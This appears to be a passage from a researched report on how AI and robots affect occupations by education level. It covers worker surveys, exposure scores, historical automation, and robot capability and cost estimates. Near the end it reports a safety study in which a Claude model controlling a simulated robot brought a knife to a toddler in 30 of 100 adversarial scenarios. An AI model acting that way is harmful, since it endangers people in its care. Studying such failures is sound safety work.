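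The imbalance in the records also partly reflects real differences in AI use. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, workers in occupations that are overrepresented on Claude and Copilot report more AI use at work (correlations of 0.25 to 0.39).

Results based on these records are less certain. The adjustment shrinks the link between observed exposure and slower projected job growth by 45 percent. When Yin and Ogut instead used workers' own reports of AI use, occupations with more AI use had faster projected growth.

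### What workers say they use AI for

A survey of the whole workforce includes people who use any company's AI products and people who don't use AI, rather than only one company's customers. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Employed respondents saw the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for their occupation. They marked the ones they do and the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their job.

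The education pattern is very clear among the occupations with the most and least AI use. In the ten with the most, 78 to 87 percent of workers use AI. All ten, including information security analysts, public relations specialists and financial advisors, normally require at least a bachelor's degree. In the ten with the least, 5 to 15 percent of workers use it. Nine of these, including janitors, painters and fast food workers, normally require a high school diploma or less, and the tenth, licensed practical nurses, requires a certificate. The objection about Claude's customers therefore can't explain the pattern at either end.

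Exposure scores differ a great deal in how well they predict use across occupations.

| Exposure score | Share of differences in AI use explained |
|---|---|
| AIOE | 53% |
| Zeta (full credit for tasks that need extra software) | 50% |
| Beta (half credit) | 40% |
| Webb's patent-based score | 23% |
| Alpha (no credit) | 5% |
| Suitability for machine learning | 0.6% |

Bick and colleagues' summary gives a range of 5 to 53 percent, which leaves out the last row. The AIOE does best even though it predates ChatGPT. Alpha probably does badly because it assumes a basic chatbot from 2023, and much of the extra software that raters had to imagine at the time now exists.

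Even the best score leaves almost half of the differences unexplained. The next table shows some of the largest gaps between actual use and the use the zeta score predicts.

| Occupation | Usual entry education | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | High school diploma | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | High school diploma | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | High school diploma | 52% | 18% |
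| Customer service representatives | High school diploma | 61% | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | High school diploma | 56% | 27% |
| Construction equipment operators | High school diploma | 20% | 61% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | None | 21% | 49% |
| Special education teachers | Bachelor's degree | 39% | 71% |
| Information security analysts | Bachelor's degree | 57% | 85% |

Clerical jobs are the main exception to the education pattern in exposure, but they are much less of an exception in how much workers report using AI. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerks may have fewer technical skills or less incentive to try AI, and that rules about confidential data may keep them from using it. Workers in jobs where AI use is higher than predicted often have more freedom to decide how they work.

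Clerical jobs may still be at risk from AI even where use is low. The survey covers only AI that workers knowingly use themselves, so it would not count an automated phone system that takes over part of a receptionist's work.

The high figure for construction equipment operators is hard to explain and may be partly chance. The results include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and at that size, a rate of 61 percent has a margin of error of about 21 points. Respondents also belong to an online panel that pays them a small amount for each survey, so the manual workers among them may be more comfortable with computers than their colleagues. That would make the education gap in AI use look smaller than it is. But the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use matches one from a survey that recruited people by mailing address, which suggests that the bias isn't large.

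Education adds little to predictions of whether a worker uses AI for an activity once we know what the activity is. The activity alone explains 11.2 percent of the differences in use. Adding the worker's education, race, sex and age raises this only to 12.7 percent, while accounting for each individual worker raises it to 44 percent. Some people use AI for nearly everything they can while others in the same job hardly use it, for reasons that have little to do with their schooling. This fits the British finding that graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation have almost the same exposure.

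Bick and colleagues also found that chat records differ widely from the survey on which work activities people use AI for. Across 332 activities, the shares of AI use in the survey have a correlation of only 0.34 with those in the Claude data, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. Software that sorts chats usually has no information on the user's occupation, so it tends to choose generic activities. It assigned 15 percent of OpenAI chats to editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. When a roofer asks a chatbot to polish an estimate, the records may therefore attribute the chat to editors, who usually have degrees. Errors like this could make the education gap in chat records look wider than it is. The survey avoids this problem because it starts from each person's occupation.

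### AI use by education in other surveys

Surveys elsewhere show similar differences. In South Korea, 51.8 percent of workers use generative AI for work, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Use is much more common among workers with a four-year degree than among those with a high school education or less. It is also more common in occupations that score higher on an index built like the AIOE. In the United States, Gallup found in 2025 that 77 percent of employees in technology used AI at work. Finance and higher education were also near the top, while use was lower in retail, manufacturing and healthcare. Industry is only a rough guide to workers' education, though, because hospitals, for example, employ both surgeons and cleaners.

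All of these figures depend on people describing their own AI use accurately. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) checks such self-reports in Europe by comparing workers' answers in a 2024 survey with the share of companies that reported using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country. The correlation was 0.86, so workers and employers broadly agree about where AI is in use.

The education gap in AI use may be smaller than it was for earlier digital technology. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares European survey data on AI from 2025 with data from the year when a similar share of people in the same country used the internet. In 15 of 16 countries, the percentage-point gap between people with a college-level education and people who left school early was smaller for AI. The median difference between the AI and internet gaps was 27.6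 points. Rising education levels explain part of this difference. After accounting for them, the difference is only 10 or 11 points, based on the seven or eight countries with enough data.

These European figures include AI use for any purpose, so they can't show whether the gap at work is closing too. A roofer who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user even if they never use AI at work.

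## Did earlier technologies affect less educated workers more?

For most of the twentieth century, new machines reduced demand for farm laborers, factory hands and other workers with little schooling, while demand for educated workers grew. By contrast, the jobs with the highest AI exposure scores mostly require a degree. Earlier technologies did not always affect less educated workers more, though. In the nineteenth century, machines often replaced skilled craftsmen and created work for unskilled workers, and computers later replaced mainly workers in the middle of the wage scale.

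### From craftsmen to clerks

Nineteenth-century factories could replace craftsmen with workers who had little training, because they split the craftsman's job into tasks that each took less skill. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, give the example of plows. In a craftsman's shop, two men needed 118 hours of labor to make one. A mechanized factory split the job into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed only 3.75 hours.

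Electricity began to change this in the late nineteenth century. Electric machinery took over much of the hauling and assembly that unskilled workers had done, and factories needed more skilled workers to run it. Companies also grew larger and hired more managers and clerks. When a new technology raises demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, economists call it skill-biased technical change. They often measure skill by schooling.

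Wages don't always reflect such a change in demand. In the early twentieth century, typewriters and calculators increased demand for clerks, who were fairly well educated. But high schools were expanding so quickly that the supply of educated clerks grew faster than demand, and clerks' pay advantage over production workers shrank. In the United States, wage gaps between more and less educated workers narrowed from 1915 to 1980 and then widened sharply as computers spread.

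### Computers and routine work

Skill-biased change can't easily explain why low-paid service jobs also grew after 1980. By 2005 their share of American working hours had risen by 30 percent, after three decades in which it was flat or falling. High-skill jobs grew as well, while the share of hours in middle-skill jobs fell.

The usual explanation builds on a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They classed a task as routine if it follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down, and they separated cognitive tasks from manual ones. The table gives examples of the four combinations and shows how computers affected each.

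| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Keeping accounts, copy typing: computers replace workers | Legal research, management decisions: computers help workers |
| Manual | Repetitive assembly: machines replace workers | Cleaning, caring for people: computers change little |

The least educated workers were not always the most affected by earlier technologies. Computers threatened routine jobs such as bookkeeping and factory work, many of which paid middling wages. They also made calculation and information cheap, which made managers and lawyers more productive. A bookkeeper with a high school diploma was more threatened by computers than a cleaner who hadn't finished high school, because cleaning a hotel room requires a person to move around and adapt to whatever is there.

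Which tasks counted as routine kept changing. In 2003, Autor and his coauthors gave driving through city traffic and reading a handwritten check as examples of non-routine tasks. In 2010, Google announced that it had modified several cars to drive themselves.

### Frey and Osborne's forecast

Frey and Osborne, of the University of Oxford, expected machine learning to take over many non-routine tasks as well. They identified three bottlenecks that would still hold automation back:

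- **Perception and manipulation:** finding one's way around a cluttered space, or handling objects with irregular shapes.
- **Creative intelligence:** coming up with new ideas or works of art.
- **Social intelligence:** persuading, negotiating and responding to other people's emotions.

With other machine learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings connected with the bottlenecks, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate a probability of "computerisation" for each of 702 occupations, and counted a probability above 0.7 as high risk.

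"The Future of Employment," published in a journal in 2017, found that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, and that this risk fell steeply as education and wages rose. The paper became the standard reference for the view that education protects workers from automation.

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is an estimate of the share of jobs that machines could technically do at some point over the following decades. It is not a forecast of unemployment, and it leaves out the new jobs that technology might create. The estimate also depends on the 70 occupations the researchers labeled by hand, because the model could only extend those judgments to other occupations.

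### Comparing the forecast with AI exposure

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched these probabilities with the Microsoft scores based on Copilot conversations. The table shows seven of the 70 occupations they matched.

| Occupation | Probability of computerization | Copilot score |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 |
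| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 0.004 | 0.03 |

The jobs that looked safest in 2013 now tend to be the most exposed. The average Copilot score is 0.17 in the high-risk group, 0.21 in the moderate-risk group and 0.29 in the low-risk group. Roofers, for example, were rated high-risk in 2013 but have low exposure now, while the reverse is true of writers. Exceptions include telemarketers, who score high on both measures, and surgeons, who score low on both.

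These averages make the reversal look more complete than it is. The 70 occupations come only from the top 40 and bottom 40 of the Microsoft ranking, so every job in between is left out. Twelve of the 16 low-risk occupations are in the top 40, but so are 15 of the 36 high-risk ones, many of them clerical or sales jobs.

Two of Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks were much weaker than they expected. They assumed that computers do best when someone can specify a problem and measure success. Writing a story or consoling a customer doesn't fit that description, but LLMs learned to do a good deal of both from text. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as jokes written by people. In a 2025 study, several LLMs averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. The emotional intelligence tests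 were written, so they are weaker evidence about jobs that involve calming someone face to face.

The physical bottleneck has been a more lasting barrier to automation. Frey and Osborne identified it, yet their model gave roofers a 90 percent probability of computerization, probably because roofing needs little originality or persuasion, so only the physical ratings could have lowered its score. Broady and colleagues describe robots that can play badminton or pick up a dropped object, but robots with these skills are still far from being able to replace a roof. The forecast had no fixed date, so it could still come true for manual jobs if robots become capable enough.

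This also explains why the education gradient changed direction. LLMs weakened the barriers to automating creative and social work, which is more common in jobs that require a degree. Many jobs that require little schooling were protected only by the physical barrier, which software can't remove.

Employment doesn't yet show such a reversal. From 2019 to 2024, it fell by an average of 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and 6 percent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk ones. The high-risk group declined less than the moderate-risk group only because the number of people working as models grew by 131 percent. Without that occupation, the high-risk average would also be about −6 percent. These averages cover small sets of unusual occupations during a pandemic, so they are weak evidence of AI's effects.

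### Separate scores for robots, software and AI

Frey and Osborne combined robots and software in one probability. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) gave occupations a separate score for each technology, based on the text of patents. Webb looked for verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", that appear both in an occupation's task descriptions and in patents for the technology. The more often an occupation's pairs appear in robot patents, for example, the higher its robot score.

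Low-wage jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software, and high-wage jobs to AI. The AI scores peak near the 90th percentile of wages. This matches the order described so far, in which machines replaced manual workers, computers replaced routine office workers, and AI then reached professional work.

Wages are only a rough guide to schooling, but the Brookings study described earlier also used Webb's AI scores and found that workers with bachelor's degrees were the most exposed. The scores predate ChatGPT, so the high exposure of educated workers does not come only from recent ratings of chatbots.

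Patents show what people have invented, though, not what employers use. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, Webb's AI score explained less than half as much of the variation in AI use among occupations as the AIOE did. RAND (2023), an American research organization, found that every US occupation had some exposure to technology patents by 1989, and that the tasks workers do least frequently have the most exposure.

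### Measuring technology since 1850

Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (*Technology and Labor Markets*, 2025) extended the patent approach to almost two centuries and tested it against changes in employment. They had an LLM with web search list the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, about 14 per occupation. Another LLM summarized each patent's main innovation. The researchers then turned the tasks and summaries into numerical vectors, with similar meanings placed close together.

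A task counts as exposed to a patent if their similarity is in the top 5 percent for that decade. The task's exposure is the share of patents it is exposed to. Each occupation then has an average exposure across its tasks and a concentration, which is the variance of exposure across those tasks.

Suppose two occupations have ten tasks each. In the first, every task matches 2 percent of new patents. In the second, two tasks match 10 percent each and the other eight match none. Both have an average exposure of 2 percent, but the variance is 0 in the first and 16 in the second (in squared percentage points). Workers in the second occupation can spend more time on the eight unexposed tasks, which may even make them more valuable to an employer, while workers in the first have no unexposed tasks to shift to.

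The researchers' economic model therefore predicts employment growth roughly as follows:

Employment growth = −b × average exposure + c × concentration + d × growth in industry patents

The last term reflects the chance that innovation makes an industry's products cheaper or better, so the industry sells more and hires more people. The data support all three parts. When average exposure is one standard deviation higher, an occupation's employment growth over the next decade is 11 to 13 percentage points lower. One standard deviation more concentration adds back 6 to 7 points.

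Inventors might have targeted jobs where workers were becoming scarce, which could distort these results. Schmidt and colleagues checked for this by predicting new patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, and the estimates barely changed. But exposure and concentration explain only a few percent of the differences in employment growth among occupations, because many other things affect employment over ten years.

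They matter more for broad groups. The researchers ranked occupations by the share of workers with at least a year of college and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. This measures workers' schooling, although the paper often calls it education requirements. The table shows how much faster per year the employment share of the top fifth grew than that of the bottom fifth.

| Period | Actual difference (percentage points) | Difference explained by technology |
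|---|---|---|
| 1910–2020 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1910–1960 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1950–1990 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–2020 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Technology favored educated occupations in every period and accounts for about a third of their faster growth over the century. Other causes, such as the expansion of schooling, must explain the rest.

The type of task exposed helps explain why the effect was smaller after 1980. Occupations whose manual tasks were exposed to new technology lost employment throughout the century. Those whose cognitive tasks were exposed gained employment from 1910 to 1970 but lost it from 1960 to 2020, so computers had begun to replace some cognitive work long before LLMs. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear effect in either period.

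The oldest data are the least reliable. Official job descriptions go back only to 1939. In a comment published with the paper, the economist William Kerr warns that an LLM may project today's knowledge onto earlier jobs. The results are also weak for 1880 to 1920, which is one reason the education comparison starts in 1910.

### A prediction for AI

Schmidt and colleagues then used the same model to predict how AI will change demand for different occupations over the next decade. To do this, they had to decide which tasks AI can take over:

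| Type of task | Assumed exposure to AI |
|---|---|
| Cognitive, less than one year of preparation | Full |
| Cognitive, one to five years | Half |
| Cognitive, more than five years | None |
| Manual or interpersonal | None |

They also assumed that AI will get cheaper by about 14 percent a year, as computers did from 1984 to 2015. At that rate, its price would fall by almost four-fifths in ten years.

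The table shows the predictions made with these assumptions and those made with the beta scores instead. Each number is the yearly change in demand for the first group relative to the second. "Mid-wage manual jobs" are those in production, transportation and construction.

| Comparison | Original assumptions | Beta scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated vs. least educated occupations | −0.65% | −1.21% |
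| Managers vs. mid-wage manual jobs | −0.59% | −1.05% |
| Sales and professional jobs vs. mid-wage manual jobs | −0.29% | −0.82% |
| Clerical and technical jobs vs. mid-wage manual jobs | −0.85% | −1.12% |
| Occupations with the most women vs. those with the fewest | −0.53% | −0.56% |

Demand would shift toward occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often men, the opposite of the shift technology caused in the twentieth century. The shift would be fairly slow. At 0.65 percent a year, demand for the most educated occupations would fall about 6 percent behind demand for the least educated over a decade. If demand for the least educated occupations grew by 10 percent in that time, demand for the most educated would still grow by about 3 percent.

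The least educated occupations would gain relative to the most educated, but with the original assumptions, demand would shrink most in occupations with average levels of education. Clerical work is probably a large part of the reason, since it consists mostly of cognitive tasks that take little time to learn.

These results seem to conflict with the BLS projections, in which highly exposed jobs that require a bachelor's degree grow faster than average. Much of the difference arises because BLS projects total employment, which also grows for reasons unrelated to AI, while Schmidt and colleagues isolate the effect of AI. The number of accountants, for example, could therefore rise, but by less than it would have without AI.

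### What would overturn the prediction

The direction of the prediction follows largely from the assumption that AI replaces cognitive work but not manual work. The beta scores don't test this assumption, because they also treat nearly all manual tasks as unexposed. The historical data mainly help estimate how strongly employment responds once AI can do a task.

AI might instead help workers with cognitive tasks more than it replaces them, as technologies did before the 1960s. Demand for educated workers could then rise. The model also leaves out new tasks that AI might create. Its authors acknowledge that these could shift demand toward whichever occupations perform them.

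More capable AI could have the opposite effect. The original assumptions treat cognitive tasks that take more than five years of preparation as protected from AI and those that take one to five years as half protected. If AI can do these tasks too, highly educated occupations would probably fare worse than predicted.

It is also uncertain how well workers can switch to the tasks that AI leaves them. In a second comment on the paper, the economist Christina Patterson points out that the LLM's task lists split some jobs into artificial pieces. An LLM gave Patterson 12 tasks for a 1920s telephone operator, but most of them, such as plugging in cords and watching lights, were parts of connecting calls. The automatic exchange made connecting calls by hand unnecessary, and operators had little else to switch to.

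Patterson therefore suggests another reason concentrated exposure did less harm in the past: it may have affected mostly minor tasks. If so, the model is too optimistic about jobs such as translation, in which AI takes over the main task, and may be too pessimistic about jobs in which it takes over only minor ones. When the researchers presented the paper, the economist Michèle Tertilt doubted that demand for women's work would fall, because teachers and nurses probably spend only a few hours on tasks that AI could do. Dimitris Papanikolaou, a co-author, replied that the result comes from the many women in clerical and administrative jobs.

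Robots are the most direct threat to the prediction because they could take over the manual tasks considered safe. Kerr agrees that AI would mostly affect better-paid work if it stayed purely cognitive. But companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robotics, and he writes that, given that investment, "all bets are off" about which occupations machines are most likely to replace.

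## Would capable robots reverse the pattern?

The AIOE, the beta score and observed exposure cover only software, so they leave out most physical work. A robot that could lay shingles would not raise a roofer's score on any of them.

Two measures from autumn 2026 cover this missing work, and both show higher robot exposure in jobs that require less schooling. Capable robots could therefore remove much of the education gap in exposure, but they probably wouldn't reverse it, because office jobs would still be exposed to LLMs. The main obstacle for now is cost, since robots are cheaper than people for only a tiny part of the work they can do.

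### Robot exposure by ability

Sartor and colleagues used an LLM to extract 16 robot capabilities from 78 research papers, industry reports and standards. The capabilities include grasping objects, moving over terrain, sensing touch and working alongside people. A second LLM rated how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities, answering in turn as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. The researchers put the average ratings into the AIOE formula and standardized the results for 774 occupations in the same way.

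Pile-driver operators, whose AI exposure is among the lowest, have the highest robot exposure. Sewing machine operators come second, and heavy truck drivers are also in the top ten. Of the 20 occupations with the lowest robot exposure, 18 are college teachers of various subjects. The other two are telemarketers and door-to-door sellers, who don't need a degree and don't do much lifting.

The researchers then sorted the occupations into 20 equal groups by required education. Average robot exposure falls from +0.85 in the group with the lowest requirements to −1.22 in the group with the highest, and the rank correlation is −0.71. The link with wages is weaker (−0.42), partly because some physical jobs pay well.

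The table compares the two kinds of exposure for some of the 22 job families.

| Job family | Robot exposure | AI exposure (AIOE) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | +0.92 | −0.84 |
| Food preparation and serving | +0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | +0.06 | +0.12 |
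| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | +1.45 |
| Education and library | −1.45 | +1.02 |

Across all 22 families, the two rankings are almost exact opposites, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This is partly because both scores average the same 52 abilities with the same weights, so a job that puts more weight on dexterity automatically puts less on writing. The reversal therefore mostly confirms that physical jobs tend to require little schooling, and isn't an independent finding about robots.

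Strength matters less to the robot score than spatial orientation (knowing where one is in relation to other things) or precise control of machines. An ability's total relatedness to the 16 capabilities can be at most 16. Spatial orientation gets 11.75 and precise control gets 7.39, while lifting strength gets 3.51 and stamina 2.08, both far above written expression at 0.31. This helps explain why people who operate heavy equipment rank so high, and why airline pilots, who usually need a bachelor's degree, are 14th.

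Sartor and colleagues call their measure an upper bound. They told the LLM to assume a robot already had each capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and whether such a robot exists. A score of +1.12 for construction therefore doesn't mean that robots can do construction work today.

The scores are also only a ranking. When a different LLM rated the same pairs, the occupation scores correlated at 0.98 with the originals, so the order doesn't depend much on the model. But when seven people rated a sample of 50 pairs, the level of their ratings differed from the LLM's. We can say that a truck driver is more exposed to robots than a teacher, but not that robots could do a particular share of the driver's work.

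### What today's robots can do

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, starts from tasks instead of abilities and from robots that already exist. It defines a robot as an autonomous machine that senses and acts in the physical world. The researchers had Claude assess about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations and judge in which settings a robot can do each physical task today:

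- a place designed around the robot, such as an assembly line
- a fairly orderly workplace that people share, such as a warehouse
- a place where conditions keep changing, such as a city street

The South Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working time and that robots can do 74 percent of that in at least one setting. This amounts to 34 percent of all working time.

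Robots can do most of that 34 percent only in limited settings. A fastening task could count because a robot can do it on a factory line, even if no robot can do it on a steep, wet roof. An AI model produced the ratings, and it sometimes inferred what robots can do from examples of similar tasks. A few errors would hardly affect the national total, but they could change a single occupation's figure a lot.

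As in the other measure, workers exposed to robots are less educated and lower paid than average, and more often men. But robots and LLMs together cover about 80 percent of working time. Robots can do 34 percent, so LLMs must be relevant to roughly another 46 percent, most of it in offices.

This is why robots would even out exposure across jobs rather than reverse the pattern. In the invented example from the first section, a roofer has a beta score of 0.05 because nine of ten tasks are physical. If robots could do seven of those nine, the roofer's combined exposure would rise to 0.75, the same as the budget analyst's, which would not fall. The pattern would reverse only if AI could do a larger share of the work in jobs that don't require a degree than in jobs that do. That could happen if robots took over nearly all manual tasks while some professional tasks still needed a person.

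### What a robot's work costs

Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for 0.3 percent of job tasks, weighted by working time. They would be cheaper for less than 1 percent of the hours of work that they can technically do.

The estimate compares the yearly cost of getting the same amount of work from a robot and from a person. According to 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese report on the study, the robot's side includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. In simplified form:

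Yearly cost = (purchase + installation) ÷ years of use + maintenance + power + supervision

As an invented example, suppose a packing robot costs $120,000 to buy and install and lasts five years, which is $24,000 a year. Maintenance, power and supervision add $26,000 for a single shift of 2,000 hours a year. The total is $50,000, or $25 an hour. A second shift doubles the running costs but not the $24,000, so the hourly cost falls to $19. If the robot works half as fast as a person, each hour of human work it replaces costs twice as much.

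| Robot's speed | One shift | Two shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a person's | $25 | $19 |
| Half a person's | $50 | $38 |

If a human packer costs the employer $22 an hour, the robot is cheaper in only one of the four cases. A factory that runs day and night might buy it, while a small shop with the same task would not.

Differences in what people count also explain why published estimates vary so much. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) puts the disagreement in its title. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) compares a widely cited projection of $2 an hour with a public filing that implies about $51 an hour on a single shift. The filing is only one case, but its figure is based on an actual price.

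A robot may also need help with the tasks around its main one. 최 reports that a robot with a camera and AI can weld, but that automating a welder's whole job would cost about five times as much as paying a person, because the job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result. The economics are much better for packing, since robots can do 97 percent of the work, which leaves little for a person or a second machine.

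### How fast prices would have to fall

Anthropic estimates that it will take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than people for 10 percent of job tasks if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3 percent a year. The next 20 percent drop in price, which would take about seven years, would raise the share only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

A price that falls 3 percent a year for 40 years ends at about 30 percent of its starting level (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30), so the estimate implies that prices have to fall by around 70 percent. The table shows how long that would take at other rates, if nothing else changed.

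| Price decline per year | Years until prices are 70% lower |
|---|---|
| 3% (past trend for robots) | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 14% (computers, 1984–2015) | 8 |
| 20% | 5 |

The 40-year figure depends mostly on one assumption. At the rate computers became cheaper, the same point would arrive in about 2034.

Mass production is the main reason to expect a faster decline. Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in October 2026 that the company had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoid robots a year. At that rate, the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, so those sales were at most about 8,000. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Going from 8,000 robots to a million takes seven doublings, and a 16 percent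 drop per doubling would be enough to make them 70 percent cheaper. But the line may make fewer robots than it was designed to, and Palihapitiya invests in technology companies. Other investors are backing machines built for a single industrial job, which may never be made in such numbers.

Robots can also become cheaper to use even if their price doesn't fall. In the packing example, software that doubled a slow robot's speed would halve the cost of its work.

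On the other hand, a cheaper machine may still be expensive to supervise. If the packing robot's purchase and installation costs fell by 70 percent and its running costs stayed the same, the cost of an hour of its work would fall by only about a third, from $25 to about $17. 中村 notes that the study also tries a scenario with faster progress, but that its calculations hold wages and the content of jobs fixed. If robots pushed down packers' wages, for example, people would stay competitive for longer.

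### What industrial robots did to workers without degrees

Industrial robots have been welding, painting and assembling for decades, and their effects are the closest thing to direct evidence on this question. *Robots and Jobs* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2020) compared US local labor markets that had many jobs in industries where robots were spreading, such as car manufacturing, with those that had few, from 1990 to 2007. To avoid mistaking a local slump for an effect of robots, the paper predicted each area's robot use from its earlier mix of industries and from robot adoption in Europe.

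"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Employment losses were largest in manual production work and among workers without a college degree. The United States had added about one robot per thousand workers at the time, so the effect was noticeable but small nationally, and much larger in car-making areas.

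Other studies found no overall job losses. *Robots at Work* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots raised productivity and had no significant effect on total employment, but they reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that new service jobs in Germany fully made up for the jobs lost in manufacturing. Existing factory workers often moved to new tasks at the same plant, but young people found fewer openings, so some chose university over vocational training.

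Massenkoff and McCrory cite this literature as one with opposing conclusions, but the findings differ much more on total employment than on which workers are harmed. In both the American and the 17-country studies, less educated workers did worse than others. Germany's results may not carry over to the United States, where employers can lay people off more easily and fewer workers have completed an apprenticeship.

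Anthropic also found that, over a 50-year period, wages and employment declined more in jobs with higher robot exposure. This is weaker evidence about cause, because many of those jobs also faced competition from imports.

The historical estimates all concern machines bolted to a factory floor. Webb's patent-based robot score covers the same older generation of technology. Robots that can move around and handle unfamiliar objects would affect many more occupations, so the estimates can't simply be scaled up to predict their impact.

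### Robots in warehouses and simulations

Robots are making the most progress in orderly places and on repetitive tasks. Even there, a small failure rate can be a problem. For example, if a robot packed parts with 96 percent success and made 100 attempts an hour, someone would need to fix a mistake every 15 minutes on average.

Specialized machines are already past the trial stage. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads trailers and containers, has moved 50 million boxes at customers' sites, and the global fleet handles about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). If a person can unload 200 to 400 boxes an hour and works 40 hours a week, the whole fleet does the work of roughly 50 to 100 people, which is still tiny compared with the size of the warehouse industry.

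General-purpose language models have also started to control robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Anthropic researchers Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models available by July control of several robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid and a simulated arm. Newer models usually did better than older ones, but the gains were uneven.

Models do much better when they have to control less of a robot's movement themselves. Berman and colleagues tested models with a robot arm on kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Models that directed the arm's movements themselves completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a separate network that had already learned to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. The combination still did worse than the network alone, although the best models came close and could help with tasks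 that the network couldn't do by itself.

Balancing a humanoid was even harder. No model got one to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model computed its next command. Without the pause, a model would have needed to send about 83 commands a second, but the models of the time could send fewer than one every two seconds.

A model can also write a program that runs the robot at full speed. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its newest models could program a real robot dog largely on their own but still struggled to make it move a beach ball precisely.

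Some of these limits are already out of date. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialized networks at handling objects. The paper's own tests, which put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations, showed a different weakness. The models nearly always acted safely when the researchers described the same situations in text, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30 percent is not a realistic accident rate. But the result suggests that a model's good written answers about caring for a child are weak evidence of how safely it would control a robot in a nursery.

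The same researchers also collected old forecasts about robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every household by 2020. Many such forecasts have failed, which is a good reason to doubt exact dates. It is a weaker reason to doubt that robots will improve, because nothing like today's AI models existed to control robots when the earlier forecasts were made.

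### Which jobs are within reach

Driving, warehouse work and packing are the low-exposure jobs closest to what robots can do, and few of them require a degree. Packing happens indoors, with objects that a company can standardize, and a robot can already be the cheaper choice. Driving takes place on unpredictable streets, but the task is much the same for millions of vehicles, so a company can spread the cost of developing the software over all of them. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities. Truck drivers, however, also secure loads and handle deliveries, which a self-driving vehicle doesn't do.

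The two robot measures disagree most about repair. Sartor and colleagues give installation and repair jobs a high score of +0.92 because the jobs use dexterity and a good sense of space. Anthropic finds that today's robots can do little general repair work, even in highly controlled settings. These findings can both be right, since the first measure covers what robots could do with all 16 capabilities and the second covers what they can do now. A repairer has to reach into a cramped space, find out what is wrong and loosen a part that has rusted in place, and the next job is usually different.

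Construction is probably somewhere in between. A machine can repeat one operation on a prepared site, but a roofer works at height on a building that someone else designed, often with unexpected damage. The high score for construction is therefore a poor guide to when robots will be used there.

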